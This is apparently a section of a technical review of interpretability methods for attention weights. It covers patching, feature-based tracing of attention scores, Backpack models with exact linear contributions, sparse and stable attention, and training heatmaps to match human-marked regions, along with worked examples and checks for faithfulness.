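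On a dataset with 37 variables, Joshi and Hauskrecht erased the three most attended variables in each layer and rescaled the rest. The mean squared error rose by 0.0417 (95 per cent interval 0.0415 to 0.0420) from its usual level of about 0.0023, making it roughly 19 times as large. Erasing the three least attended variables lowered it by only 0.00001. The increase from erasing the most attended variables differed widely between predicted variables. For blood oxygen saturation the error rose from 0.0015 to 0.1996, but for ALT, a liver enzyme, it rose only from 0.0025 to 0.0036.

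This is good evidence that the most attended variables matter as a group. It doesn't establish that the whole ranking is right, because the test compares only the top and bottom of it. Shuffling the variables in the middle wouldn't change the result.

The comparison is also uneven because the top three variables hold much more weight than the bottom three. In one lactate prediction that Joshi and Hauskrecht report in detail, the top three held 22, 17 and 11 per cent of the weight. Erasing half the total weight doubles every other weight, which could change the output considerably no matter which variables were erased. Erasing the bottom three barely changes the other weights. Two further controls would help, one erasing three variables chosen at random and the other erasing a random set that holds about as much weight as the top three.

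The test also does not rule out that other weights could produce the same predictions. The interval is narrow because there are many predictions, and it does not measure how much the result would vary if the model were trained again.

This model's weights are easier to interpret than most because each value vector comes from one variable alone, so the variable's name correctly describes what the layer reads. Serrano and Smith's models without mixing are similar, and their weights also did well.

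But the design also limits what the weights can explain. According to the model's equations, the queries depend only on which variable the model is predicting, and the keys depend only on when each variable was last measured and whether earlier measurements exist, so the measured values don't affect the weights. Joshi and Hauskrecht discuss a patient with dangerously high lactate, and relate the 22 per cent weight on bicarbonate to the acid balance of the blood. A patient with normal lactate and the same measurement times would have received the same weights. The weight may reflect a general link between the two variables, but information specific to this patient's condition reached the prediction only through the value vectors.

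### Separating the weights from the value vectors

Activation patching, the kind of swap Jiang and colleagues made between two runs, can test a head's weights and its value vectors separately if we copy only one of them at a time. *Attribution Patching* explains that the copied quantity can be anything from the model's whole internal state at one position to a single neuron.

This example uses the pair "The key to the cabinet" and "The keys to the cabinet", and two heads that each affect the margin of "is" over "are". All the numbers are invented.

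Head A attends mainly to the subject. In the singular sentence, it gives the subject a weight of 0.6 and "cabinet" 0.3. In the plural sentence, it gives the subject 0.8 and "cabinet" 0.1. The remaining 0.1 in each sentence has no effect on the margin. Each unit of weight on "key" adds 3 to the margin, each unit on "keys" subtracts 3, and each unit on "cabinet" adds 1.

Head B splits its weight between the first "The" and "to". "The" gets 0.5 in the singular sentence and 0.1 in the plural one. In both sentences, each unit of weight on "The" adds 4 and each unit on "to" subtracts 1.

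| Weights from | Value vectors from | Margin from head A | Margin from head B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singular | Singular | +2.1 | +1.5 |
| Plural | Singular | +2.5 | −0.5 |
| Singular | Plural | −1.5 | +1.5 |
| Plural | Plural | −2.3 | −0.5 |

In head A, copying the plural value vectors changes the sign of the margin, while copying the plural weights does not, so the information that the subject is plural comes from the value vector at the subject's position. In head B, the result is reversed, because the value vectors are the same in both sentences and only the weights differ. A plot would show different weights for the two sentences in both heads, so it couldn't distinguish these cases. Chen and Kim's weight transfer in the Backpack patched the weights for every sense at once.

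For a head with a linear effect on the margin, the total difference between the two runs has three parts:

$$\Delta m=\sum_j\Delta\alpha_j\,g_j+\sum_j\alpha_j\,\Delta g_j+\sum_j\Delta\alpha_j\,\Delta g_j$$

Patching the weights alone measures the first part, and patching the value vectors alone measures the second. The third part appears only when both change together. In head A, the three parts are +0.4, −3.6 and −1.2, which add up to the full difference of −4.4. The method requires two inputs whose tokens line up, because otherwise it is unclear which tokens the copied weights should apply to.

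The direction of the patch also matters. According to *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024), copying activations from a normal run into a corrupted one shows what restores the behaviour, while copying them in the other direction shows what breaks it.

Tests of necessity and sufficiency can give different answers. In one model in *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning* (2026), removing the second layer's attention left performance on a copying task largely intact, so that attention wasn't necessary for the task. Yet restoring the layer's keys and values from a normal run brought accuracy on corrupted inputs back to normal, so the layer was sufficient. The model probably had another route to the answer. Restoring the keys and values changed both the attention weights and the value vectors, so this test can't separate their effects. Restoring only the queries and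 keys would isolate the effect of the weights.

### Tracing why a head attends where it does

Even if a patch confirms that the weights matter, we still don't know why the head produced them. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) address this in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, which studies Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model from Anthropic, where they work. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the model writes "Sally". Their earlier method held the attention weights fixed, so it could show only that the model wrote "Sally" because it attended to "Sally". They consider this explanation useless because it omits why the model attended there.

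Their newer method uses sparse autoencoders, networks that express an internal vector as a sum of a few learned features, many of which people can label. Let the vector at the query position be a sum of features $u_f$ with strengths $a_f$, and let the vector at the key position be a sum of features $u_h$ with strengths $b_h$. The attention score is a product of the two vectors, so it splits into one term for each pair of features:

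$$s=\sum_f\sum_h a_f\,b_h\;u_f^{\top}W_{QK}\,u_h+\text{terms for the bias and the unexplained remainder}$$

Here $W_{QK}$ combines the query and key matrices. For "Aunt Sally", the largest terms came from features for names in general and for names of aunts and uncles. When Kamath and colleagues removed the aunt-and-uncle features from the keys of the relevant heads, the model stopped repeating "Sally" and suggested generic names for aunts instead.

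In another example, which resembles head B, the model answers "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. Both answers depend on similar features at the word "banana", but different heads carry them. One group of heads attends from the colour to "banana" when the two match, and another does so when they don't. To test this, Kamath and colleagues strengthened a "red" feature and weakened a "yellow" one, only in the queries of these heads. Attention fell in the first group and rose in the second, and the answer changed from "Yes" to "No". This is stronger evidence than a patch of the weights alone, because it links a meaningful feature to the weights and the weights to the answer.

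The method explains scores better than it explains weights. A weight depends on the scores at every position, so a high score at "banana" doesn't show why other positions received less weight. Kamath and colleagues can inspect those other scores but can't automatically find the important ones. Sparse autoencoders also leave part of each vector unexplained. In a multiple-choice example, the unexplained part prevented the researchers from tracing how the model recognised the correct answer. So far the evidence consists of case studies.

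Other researchers look for the relevant features without relying on sparse autoencoders in the same way. *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models* (Franco and Crovella, 2025) presents methods for finding the low-dimensional features that cause a head to attend to a token. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) splits attention scores into contributions from the features it identifies and measures how much of each score those features leave unexplained. Anyone who labels a head from such features should report the unexplained part.

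### How interventions can mislead

An intervention can put the model into a state that no real input would produce. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, found that common techniques often do this. According to *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026), the unusual part of the state may be either harmless, because it has no effect on later layers, or "pernicious", because it activates a hidden pathway that produces the expected output by a mechanism the model doesn't normally use.

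Combining the weights from one sentence with the value vectors of another could cause this. Suppose a unit in a later layer is inactive on all real text but responds to the mixed vector by making "are" more likely. The verb would change, and we would wrongly conclude that the weights normally convey that the subject is plural. Erasing a high weight carries a similar risk. If that weight was on an attention sink, rescaling the remaining weights can make the head's output many times larger than usual. A Backpack is safer in this respect because it has no later units that could react to an unusual mixture.

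*Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* points out that nobody knows in advance which interventions in a real network succeed for the right reason. Grant and colleagues reduce this problem with a training objective that keeps altered states closer to natural ones, which makes harmful side effects less likely but doesn't rule them out.

Later layers can also compensate for a change. In the experiment with "Aunt Sally", Kamath and colleagues had to alter roughly 3 to 10 per cent of the heads. They suspect that when one head stops attending to a position, a later head starts attending to it. When they froze the weights of all the other heads, they got the same effect by altering fewer than half as many. So changing one head may have little effect because later heads compensate. Freezing the other heads prevents this, but it also puts the model in a less natural state. Kamath and colleagues mention the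 finding in a footnote and leave a closer study to future work.

Heads can depend on one another even without compensation. If two heads both carry the information that the subject is plural, removing either one may change nothing, but removing both changes the verb. Kadem and Zheng note that the heads are then important as a combination, which a test of one head at a time will miss.

The effects of removing several heads are hard to predict for the same reason. In *Automated Attention Pattern Discovery at Scale in Large Language Models*, Katzy, Popescu and colleagues (2026) trained a separate network on the attention patterns of StarCoder2, a family of models that write code. From the patterns alone, the network could predict whether a completion would be correct with 55 to 70 per cent accuracy, depending on the task. They then used these predictions to choose heads to remove. Removing a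 few raised next-token accuracy by up to 13.6 per cent, which shows that a head can have a strong causal effect by making the output worse. Performance collapsed when they removed too many, so a small effect from one removal doesn't imply that a larger removal would be safe.

The choice of replacement value also changes what the intervention measures. Suppose a head adds 6 to the margin of "is" over "are" in singular sentences and 4 in plural ones. In a singular sentence, replacing the head's output with zero lowers the margin by 6, replacing it with the average output lowers it by 1, and replacing it with the output from a plural sentence lowers it by 2. Zeroing mostly measures the 4 that the head adds in both kinds of sentence, although only the remaining 2 depends on the subject's number. *How to use and interpret activation patching* describes the average as slightly more principled than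 zero, because zero has no special meaning inside the model.

Researchers must also choose how to measure the output. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) patched every attention head and compared the results measured by probability with those measured by logit difference. It also repeated patches in GPT-2 with prompts corrupted in several ways, including with random noise and random names. A conclusion that holds for only one of these choices may depend more on the test's design than on the model.

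### Checks before publishing a weight profile

Anyone about to publish a weight profile as an explanation could run the following checks in order. The first three take relatively little effort when trained models are available, and they can rule out a reading before anyone spends time on an intervention.

1. Measure how much each weight varies among similar inputs, and how much it differs between the groups being compared. Compare matched pairs one at a time as well as averages, because opposite changes cancel in an average.

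2. Repeat the analysis on models trained with different random seeds. *Sparsity Moves Computation* (2026), a study of small Transformers, averaged its patching results over five seeds and plotted the standard deviation. If retraining is too expensive, the claim should be limited to the one trained model.

3. Compute each position's contribution to the relevant margin, which in a deep Transformer will be only approximate. If this changes the ranking, the raw weights are the wrong thing to publish.

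4. Choose a matched random control before running the intervention. For erased weights, this means the same number of random positions, and ideally a second set with the same total weight. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) uses two controls for patched heads. One patches an equal number of random heads from outside the proposed mechanism, and the other patches the same heads from a prompt that follows the same rule with different words. The main patch has to beat both.

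5. Run the intervention that fits the claim. A claim about where a head reads from calls for copying the weights while keeping the value vectors, and a claim about a word calls for replacing that word. Try a second replacement value, and test groups of heads as well as single ones. If the effect is weak, repeat the test with the other heads' weights frozen to check for compensation.

6. Report the change in the margin next to the original margin, so that readers can judge whether it matters. For patches between two runs, also report the recovery ratio that Gidi and colleagues used. *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN* (2026) applies the same ratio to numerical predictions, where there is no choice between words to reverse. The ratio becomes unreliable when the two runs barely differ: if their outputs are only 0.1 apart, a chance shift of 0.05 looks like a recovery of 50 per cent.

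## Can a model be built or trained so that its weights can be read?

A model can be designed so that each weight, multiplied by a fixed vector that anyone can inspect, gives exactly what one input adds to the output. The Backpack works this way, but the design doesn't explain why the model set the weights as it did. Training can leave a model with far fewer attention weights to inspect, make the weights steadier when the text changes slightly, or push the model's heatmaps towards regions that people have marked. None of these properties is the same as faithfulness, although all are easy to mistake for it.

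### Why a linear readout makes contributions exact

A Backpack computes its logits by summing the weighted sense vectors and applying one linear map. Skianis and colleagues call this arrangement a linear readout. If we set one weight to zero and keep the others fixed, a word's logit falls by exactly that weight times the sense's score for the word, regardless of the other terms in the sum.

A nonlinear step after the sum breaks this rule. Suppose three senses each add 2 to a total, and a later unit caps its output at 4. Removing one sense lowers the total from 6 to 4, so the output doesn't change. Removing two lowers the output by 2, although together they contributed 4 to the total. The contributions describe the sum correctly, but not how much either removal changes the output.

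Skianis and colleagues wanted to keep the linear readout while giving the weights more freedom. In the original Backpack, the weights come from a softmax and can't be negative, so context can ignore a sense but never subtract it. Their *differential Backpack* computes two sets of softmax weights for each sense and subtracts one from the other:

$$A^{\ell}=\mathrm{softmax}(S_1^{\ell})-\lambda_\ell\,\mathrm{softmax}(S_2^{\ell})$$

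Here $S_1^{\ell}$ and $S_2^{\ell}$ are two sets of attention scores for sense $\ell$, and $\lambda_\ell$ is a learned factor. For example, if the first softmax gives three words weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the second gives them 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1, and $\lambda_\ell$ is 0.5, then the final weights are 0.65, −0.20 and 0.05. The logits are still linear in the sense vectors, so every contribution remains exact. Skianis and colleagues left out the normalization that usually follows this kind of attention because dividing by the length of the sum would make the readout nonlinear.

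The word "bank" shows how the model can use negative weights. Skianis and colleagues recorded the weights on two senses of "bank" at the word's own position. When the context changed from rivers to finance, the weight on the financial sense rose from 0.33 to 0.46, and the weight on the river sense fell from −0.10 to −0.50. In the original Backpack, the river weight barely changed because it was already close to zero.

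We still need the sense's scores to interpret the sign of a weight. Suppose the river sense has a score of 3 for "water" and −1 for "loan". A weight of −0.50 then subtracts 1.5 from the logit of "water" and adds 0.5 to that of "loan". The weight on the river sense was also negative in the river context, so we can't take a negative weight as evidence that the model has rejected a meaning.

Signed weights are also harder to read as shares. The weights for one sense add up to 1 − λ, and the average λ in the main model was 0.85, so their sum is typically about 0.15. Skianis and colleagues found that 45 per cent of the total absolute weight was negative, and that the weights were spread over more words and senses than in the original Backpack. A plot of them would be busier, although each contribution is just as exact.

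The differential Backpack's sense vectors may be easier to label than the original Backpack's. One of its senses of "rock" favours words such as "canyon" and another favours "punk" and "garage", whereas the two most relevant senses in the original both mix geology with music.

### Testing the contributions by removal

To check the contributions, Skianis and colleagues took 300 positions in a test text and found the ten word-sense combinations that contributed most to the target word's logit at each position. They removed these combinations one at a time and measured how much the logit changed. In every model with a linear readout, the contribution matched the change to about one part in a million. They then trained Backpacks with a small feed-forward network after the sum. In these models, the rank correlation between contribution and change fell to between 0.77 and 0.82, and the median contribution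 was wrong by 43 to 48 per cent.

The match in the linear models follows from the formula, so it checks the code but shows nothing new about language. The drop in the nonlinear models is more informative because it shows how much a single added layer can reduce accuracy. Both results concern removing a term from the sum, not deleting a word from the text.

Exact contributions can still be too numerous to make a useful explanation. With 16 senses per token and up to 512 tokens of context, a prediction can have up to 8,192 contributions. In the differential Backpack, removing the ten largest made the target word about 42 times less likely, while removing ten at random lowered its probability by about 1 per cent. Keeping only the ten largest made the word about 3.4 times less likely, so a short list captured much of the prediction.

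Skianis and colleagues also trained a model whose weights could take any value. Its contributions were equally exact, but removing the ten largest reduced the target's probability by a factor of only about 3, and keeping only those ten reduced it by a factor of more than 100. Its predictions depended on many small contributions, too many for a short list to cover.

Removing the ten largest contributions in the nonlinear models did nearly as much damage as in the linear models, so the approximate contributions were a fair guide to which terms mattered but a poor guide to how much each one mattered.

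Exact contributions also help people edit a model. Hewitt and colleagues found that sense 10 of many profession nouns, such as "nurse" and "CEO", carried a gender stereotype. They measured how many times more likely the favoured pronoun was than the other. Removing sense 10 from the profession noun lowered the average ratio from 4.34 to 2.88, where 1 would mean no bias. The remaining bias had to come from the noun's other senses or from the rest of the sentence, including any influence the noun had on the weights of other words.

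### What does the linear readout cost?

Skianis and colleagues compared the Backpacks with Transformers that had about the same number of parameters. The table shows perplexity, where lower is better. The two columns come from models trained on different texts, so they can't be compared with each other.

| Model | About 70 million parameters | About 350 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 21.09 | 18.02 |
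| Original Backpack | 24.60 | 20.48 |
| Differential Backpack | 23.52 | 19.96 |
| Differential Backpack with nonlinear layer | 23.09 | not tested |

At the smaller size, signed weights reduced the Backpack's gap to the Transformer by 31 per cent, from 3.51 to 2.43. At the larger size, they reduced it by 21 per cent. No one has tested whether the advantage holds in models with billions of parameters.

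The nonlinear layer lowered perplexity by only 0.43, or 18 per cent of the remaining gap. Skianis and colleagues attribute the rest to depth. A Transformer would use the parameters that produce the sense vectors for more layers, and a Transformer with only 8 layers, like the one inside the smaller Backpack, had a perplexity of 23.38. They conclude that the linear readout itself barely raises perplexity. This estimate depends on the one nonlinear layer they tried, and a larger network after the sum might have lowered perplexity further.

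Models with the same perplexity can also differ in what they do well. Hewitt and colleagues' largest Backpack matches the perplexity of a Transformer the same size as the one inside it. The Backpack did better on a test that depends on distant context, but it scored 76.3 per cent on a test of English grammar, where the Transformer scored 81.9. Anyone who uses a Backpack to study verb agreement should therefore be cautious about applying the results to Transformers.

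### What exact contributions leave out

Like Chen and Kim's saliency scores, exact contributions show how a Backpack uses its weights but not why the Transformer inside it set them as it did. Hewitt and colleagues, who deny that any architecture is inherently interpretable, also describe two limits of the sense vectors. People usually label a sense from its few highest-scoring words, although it has a score for every word in the vocabulary, and senses are hard to interpret when a token is only a fragment of a word.

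Removing a component from a trained model can exaggerate its importance. Skianis and colleagues set all the negative weights in the trained differential Backpack to zero and rescaled the rest so that each sense's weights kept their original total. Perplexity rose from 23.5 to 350. But the original Backpack, which never had negative weights, reached 24.60, about 1 point worse than the intact differential model.

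The damage shows that this trained model depends on its negative weights, because the senses and the positive weights developed alongside them. It doesn't show that the task requires negative weights. The edit also changed the positive weights, so the example weights of 0.65, −0.20 and 0.05 would become about 0.46, 0 and 0.04.

Removing the negative weights did slightly less harm after words with eight or more meanings than after words with one, and the most harm after punctuation, fragments and other tokens missing from the dictionary. If negative weights mainly suppressed unwanted meanings, as the "bank" example suggests, the harm should have been greatest after words with many meanings. In a separate test of whether a word had the same meaning in two sentences, signed weights gave no measurable advantage, although all the models performed close to chance. The "bank" example therefore shows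 one use of negative weights clearly but is a poor guide to what they do in general.

### Training a model to use fewer attention weights

In an ordinary Transformer, every attention weight is above zero, so even a position that seems irrelevant contributes something to the output. Sparse attention sets many weights to exactly zero. One method, sparsemax, subtracts the same amount from every score, sets negative results to zero, and chooses the amount so that the rest sum to 1. Scores of 1, 0.5 and −0.5 become weights of 0.75, 0.25 and 0, where softmax would give about 0.55, 0.33 and 0.12.

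In *Is Sparse Attention more Interpretable?*, Meister, Lazov and colleagues (2021) tested whether sparse attention weights single out the words that influence a text classifier. They used recurrent networks and Transformers on two sets of film reviews and one set of news posts. The sparse weights could point to a few important internal vectors, but each of those vectors depended on many words. On a scale from 0 (only one word influences a vector) to 1 (all words influence it equally), the averages for sparse attention ranged from 0.46 to 0.91.

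Many words also influenced the final answer, with or without sparse attention. On the IMDb reviews, attention agreed less with other measures of a word's importance as the weights became sparser. Meister and colleagues suspect that the models respond to sparsity by spreading information across more vectors. They acknowledge that the other measures aren't a perfect standard either.

One of their supporting results is unclear. They report a negative correlation between the sparsity setting and how widely importance was spread over the words, and conclude that importance was spread more widely when attention was sparser. But they define a higher setting as sparser, so a negative correlation would mean the opposite. Their case doesn't depend on this result, because importance remained widely spread at every setting.

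More recent work makes attention sparse throughout a model, which addresses part of this problem. Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, took trained language models and added a gate to every connection between two positions in a head. The head's output becomes

$$r_i=\sum_{j\le i}z_{ij}\,a_{ij}\,v_j,\qquad z_{ij}\in\{0,1\}$$

where $z_{ij}$ is 1 if the gate is open and 0 if it is closed. The query and key determine the probability that a gate opens. Further training reduces the expected number of open gates while keeping the model's prediction loss near a chosen target. If the loss is below the target, the training pushes harder for closed gates, and if the loss is above it, the push weakens.

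The gates act after the softmax, so the remaining weights no longer have to sum to 1. If all of a head's gates are closed, the head adds nothing, which removes one reason for attention sinks.

In GPT-2, only 0.22 per cent of the connections stayed open. For the 64-token texts in this experiment, that is about 5 to 9 connections per head, depending on whether the total includes connections to later tokens, which the model cannot use. In OLMo, a model with 7 billion parameters, 0.44 per cent stayed open. Both models performed slightly worse than the originals, with target losses corresponding to perplexities about 2 per cent higher in GPT-2 and 4 per cent higher in OLMo.

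Draye and colleagues then looked for the smallest set of components that accounted for at least 90 per cent of a model's preference for the right answer on tasks such as continuing a repeated string of letters. They ranked components by patching each one separately, kept the highest-ranked, and froze the rest. Across the tasks, the sparse models needed up to 4 times fewer attention heads and up to 100 times fewer connections between components.

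This makes information much easier to trace through the layers. Meister and colleagues examined sparse weights over vectors that had already mixed information from many words. If the earlier attention layers are also sparse, information can mix through fewer routes, and a person can follow each one. When a gate is closed, the head took nothing from that position, but when it is open, the contribution still depends on the value vector.

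However, the explanation applies to the sparse model and may not apply to the original. Draye and colleagues suggest that sparsity brings out the "minimal functional backbone" of a model's behaviour, but very different attention weights can produce nearly the same outputs, so the extra training may have replaced the original method with a simpler one. This matters only to someone who wants to explain the original model rather than deploy the sparse one. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on how models work internally, lists the need to fine-tune a trained language model as the main limitation of the approach.

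Other researchers make the model's learned parameters sparse instead of its attention. These parameters are often called weights too, but unlike attention weights, they stay the same for every text. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) describes models in which most parameters are zero. The parts needed for a set of simple tasks were about 16 times smaller than in dense models with a similar prediction loss. Disabling those parts severely impaired performance on the tasks, which is evidence that the model needed them.

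*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that people can individually explain a substantial fraction of the remaining parameters, far more than in dense models. But the same survey lists unstable training and difficulty scaling up as the main limitations of this approach. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* proposes connecting a sparse model to an existing dense one by training the sparse model jointly with linear maps that translate between the two models' internal vectors. This might help researchers test whether a mechanism in the sparse model also operates in the dense one.

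### Training for stable weights

Hu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *SEAT*, addressed a different complaint, that attention weights can change a great deal when someone replaces a word with a synonym or trains the model again. They define stable attention by three conditions. The new weights must lead to nearly the same predictions as the ordinary ones. The words with the highest weights must be largely the same. And a small disturbance of the new weights must not change the prediction much:

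$$D\big(y(\tilde w),\,y(\tilde w+\delta)\big)\le\epsilon\quad\text{for every }\delta\text{ with }\lVert\delta\rVert\le R$$

Here $\tilde w$ holds the new weights, $y$ is the predicted distribution, and $D$ measures how far two predictions differ. Training repeatedly searches for the most damaging disturbance δ of size up to *R* and adjusts the weights to withstand it.

They tested this on four classification datasets, using recurrent networks and BERT, each with an attention layer on top. In one test, they replaced a single word with its closest synonym. For BERT on the SST film reviews, the ordinary attention weights diverged by an average of 0.315, out of a maximum of about 0.69. With stable attention, the divergence was below 0.00001. The F1 score fell only slightly, from 0.912 to 0.907.

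Hu and colleagues' definition limits how far stable weights can address Chen and Kim's warning that small variations can affect predictions. Under this definition, only the attention weights change, while the vectors they multiply and the output layer stay fixed. In a two-way classifier of this kind, the margin is linear in the weights. A disturbance δ therefore shifts the margin by $\sum_j\delta_jg_j$ whatever the weights were before, where $g_j$ is again the effect on the margin of a unit of weight on position *j*.

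The new weights can make the probability less sensitive only by moving the margin further from zero. For example, increasing the margin by 0.5 raises a probability of 0.50 to 0.62, but raises a probability of 0.99 only to 0.994. To reduce the effect on the margin itself, training would also have to change the vectors or the output layer.

Stability also isn't evidence of faithfulness. A model that gave every word the same weight would be perfectly stable, and Wiegreffe and Pinter found that equal weights worked almost as well as learned ones on the SST reviews. The requirement to keep the same top words should discourage this, and the training also penalises changes in the size of those words' weights. But the requirement assumes that the original ranking was a good explanation. If ordinary attention gives its highest weight to a word that contributes little, stable attention will tend to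 do the same, and more consistently.

Hu and colleagues' removal tests are more relevant to faithfulness. Stable attention scored best or tied for best in all their comparisons. With BERT on the SST reviews, a measure of how much the prediction depends on the top words rose from 0.003 to 0.497. This suggests that the method improved the weights in some respects, at least in classifiers with a single attention layer on top.

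### Training a model to look where people look

If people have marked the relevant part of each input, training can reward a model for concentrating on it. *CAMAL* (Hundal, Dong and colleagues, 2026) does this for image classifiers, using outlines of the object in each picture. The "attention" it trains is a heatmap from Grad-CAM rather than a set of attention weights. Grad-CAM combines a network's internal image features according to how strongly each affects the score of the chosen class.

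Their training loss adds a simple term to the usual one:

$$\mathcal L=\mathcal L_{\text{class}}+\lambda\,(h_{\text{out}}-h_{\text{in}})$$

where $h_{\text{in}}$ is the average heat inside the outline, $h_{\text{out}}$ is the average heat outside it, and λ sets the strength of the term. They compared the method with one that gets its target regions from CLIP, a model trained on images and text, instead of from outlines.

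Hundal and colleagues trained six kinds of network on breast ultrasound scans and images of pets and flowers. They measured alignment as the area shared by the heatmap and the outline, divided by the total area the two covered. Their method scored 34 to 43 per cent on the scans and 67 to 81 per cent on the other images. The method based on CLIP never scored above 13 per cent. Their method also had higher average accuracy than ordinary training in 16 of the 18 combinations of network and dataset, though not always significantly.

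High alignment is unsurprising, because the training rewarded it directly. To test faithfulness, Hundal and colleagues removed pixels, hottest first, and plotted the model's confidence. The area under the curve was 39 per cent lower than with the CLIP method, which means confidence fell sooner. When they restored the pixels to a blank image in the same order, the area was 35.3 per cent higher. In these models, better alignment was accompanied by better faithfulness.

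*Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains* (Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which they did not. The researchers trained a network to recognise three types of brain tumour from 3,064 MRI images of 233 patients. They trained a second version with the added goal of making the heatmap for a flipped or cropped image match the original image's heatmap after the same flip or crop. Neither version saw the tumour outlines during training.

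| Measure | Ordinary training | With consistent heatmaps | Better if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hottest pixel lies inside the tumour | 27.2% | 36.0% | Higher |
| Share of heat inside the tumour | 11.2% | 18.0% | Higher |
| Confidence as important pixels return | 0.73 | 0.78 | Higher |
| Confidence as important pixels disappear | 0.36 | 0.41 | Lower |
| Effect of removing important regions | 0.57 | 0.57 | Higher |

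The heatmaps overlapped more with the tumours, but one measure of faithfulness improved, one got worse and one stayed the same. The differences in faithfulness were about as large as the variation between subsets of patients, and the study used one dataset and one random seed. It therefore can't rule out an improvement in faithfulness, but it does show that better localization alone isn't enough to claim one.

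On this dataset, a faithful heatmap can score badly on localization. According to earlier work that Akter and colleagues cite, a model can predict the type of tumour from parts of the image outside the tumour, such as the anatomy visible in the chosen slice. If a model relied on those parts, a faithful heatmap would have to highlight them. With ordinary training, the network recognised almost 95 per cent of pituitary tumours, although the heatmap's hottest pixel lay inside the tumour in only 7 per cent of cases.

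Both studies trained heatmaps, but the same problem would arise if a training loss rewarded attention weights that matched words people had marked. The match would reflect the reward, so it would not be independent evidence that the model relied on those words. In a long text, the weights might shift to the marked words without changing the head's output. Training can also make the weights look harmless while the model still uses input it appears to ignore. Meister and colleagues mention this danger, citing a 2020 study.
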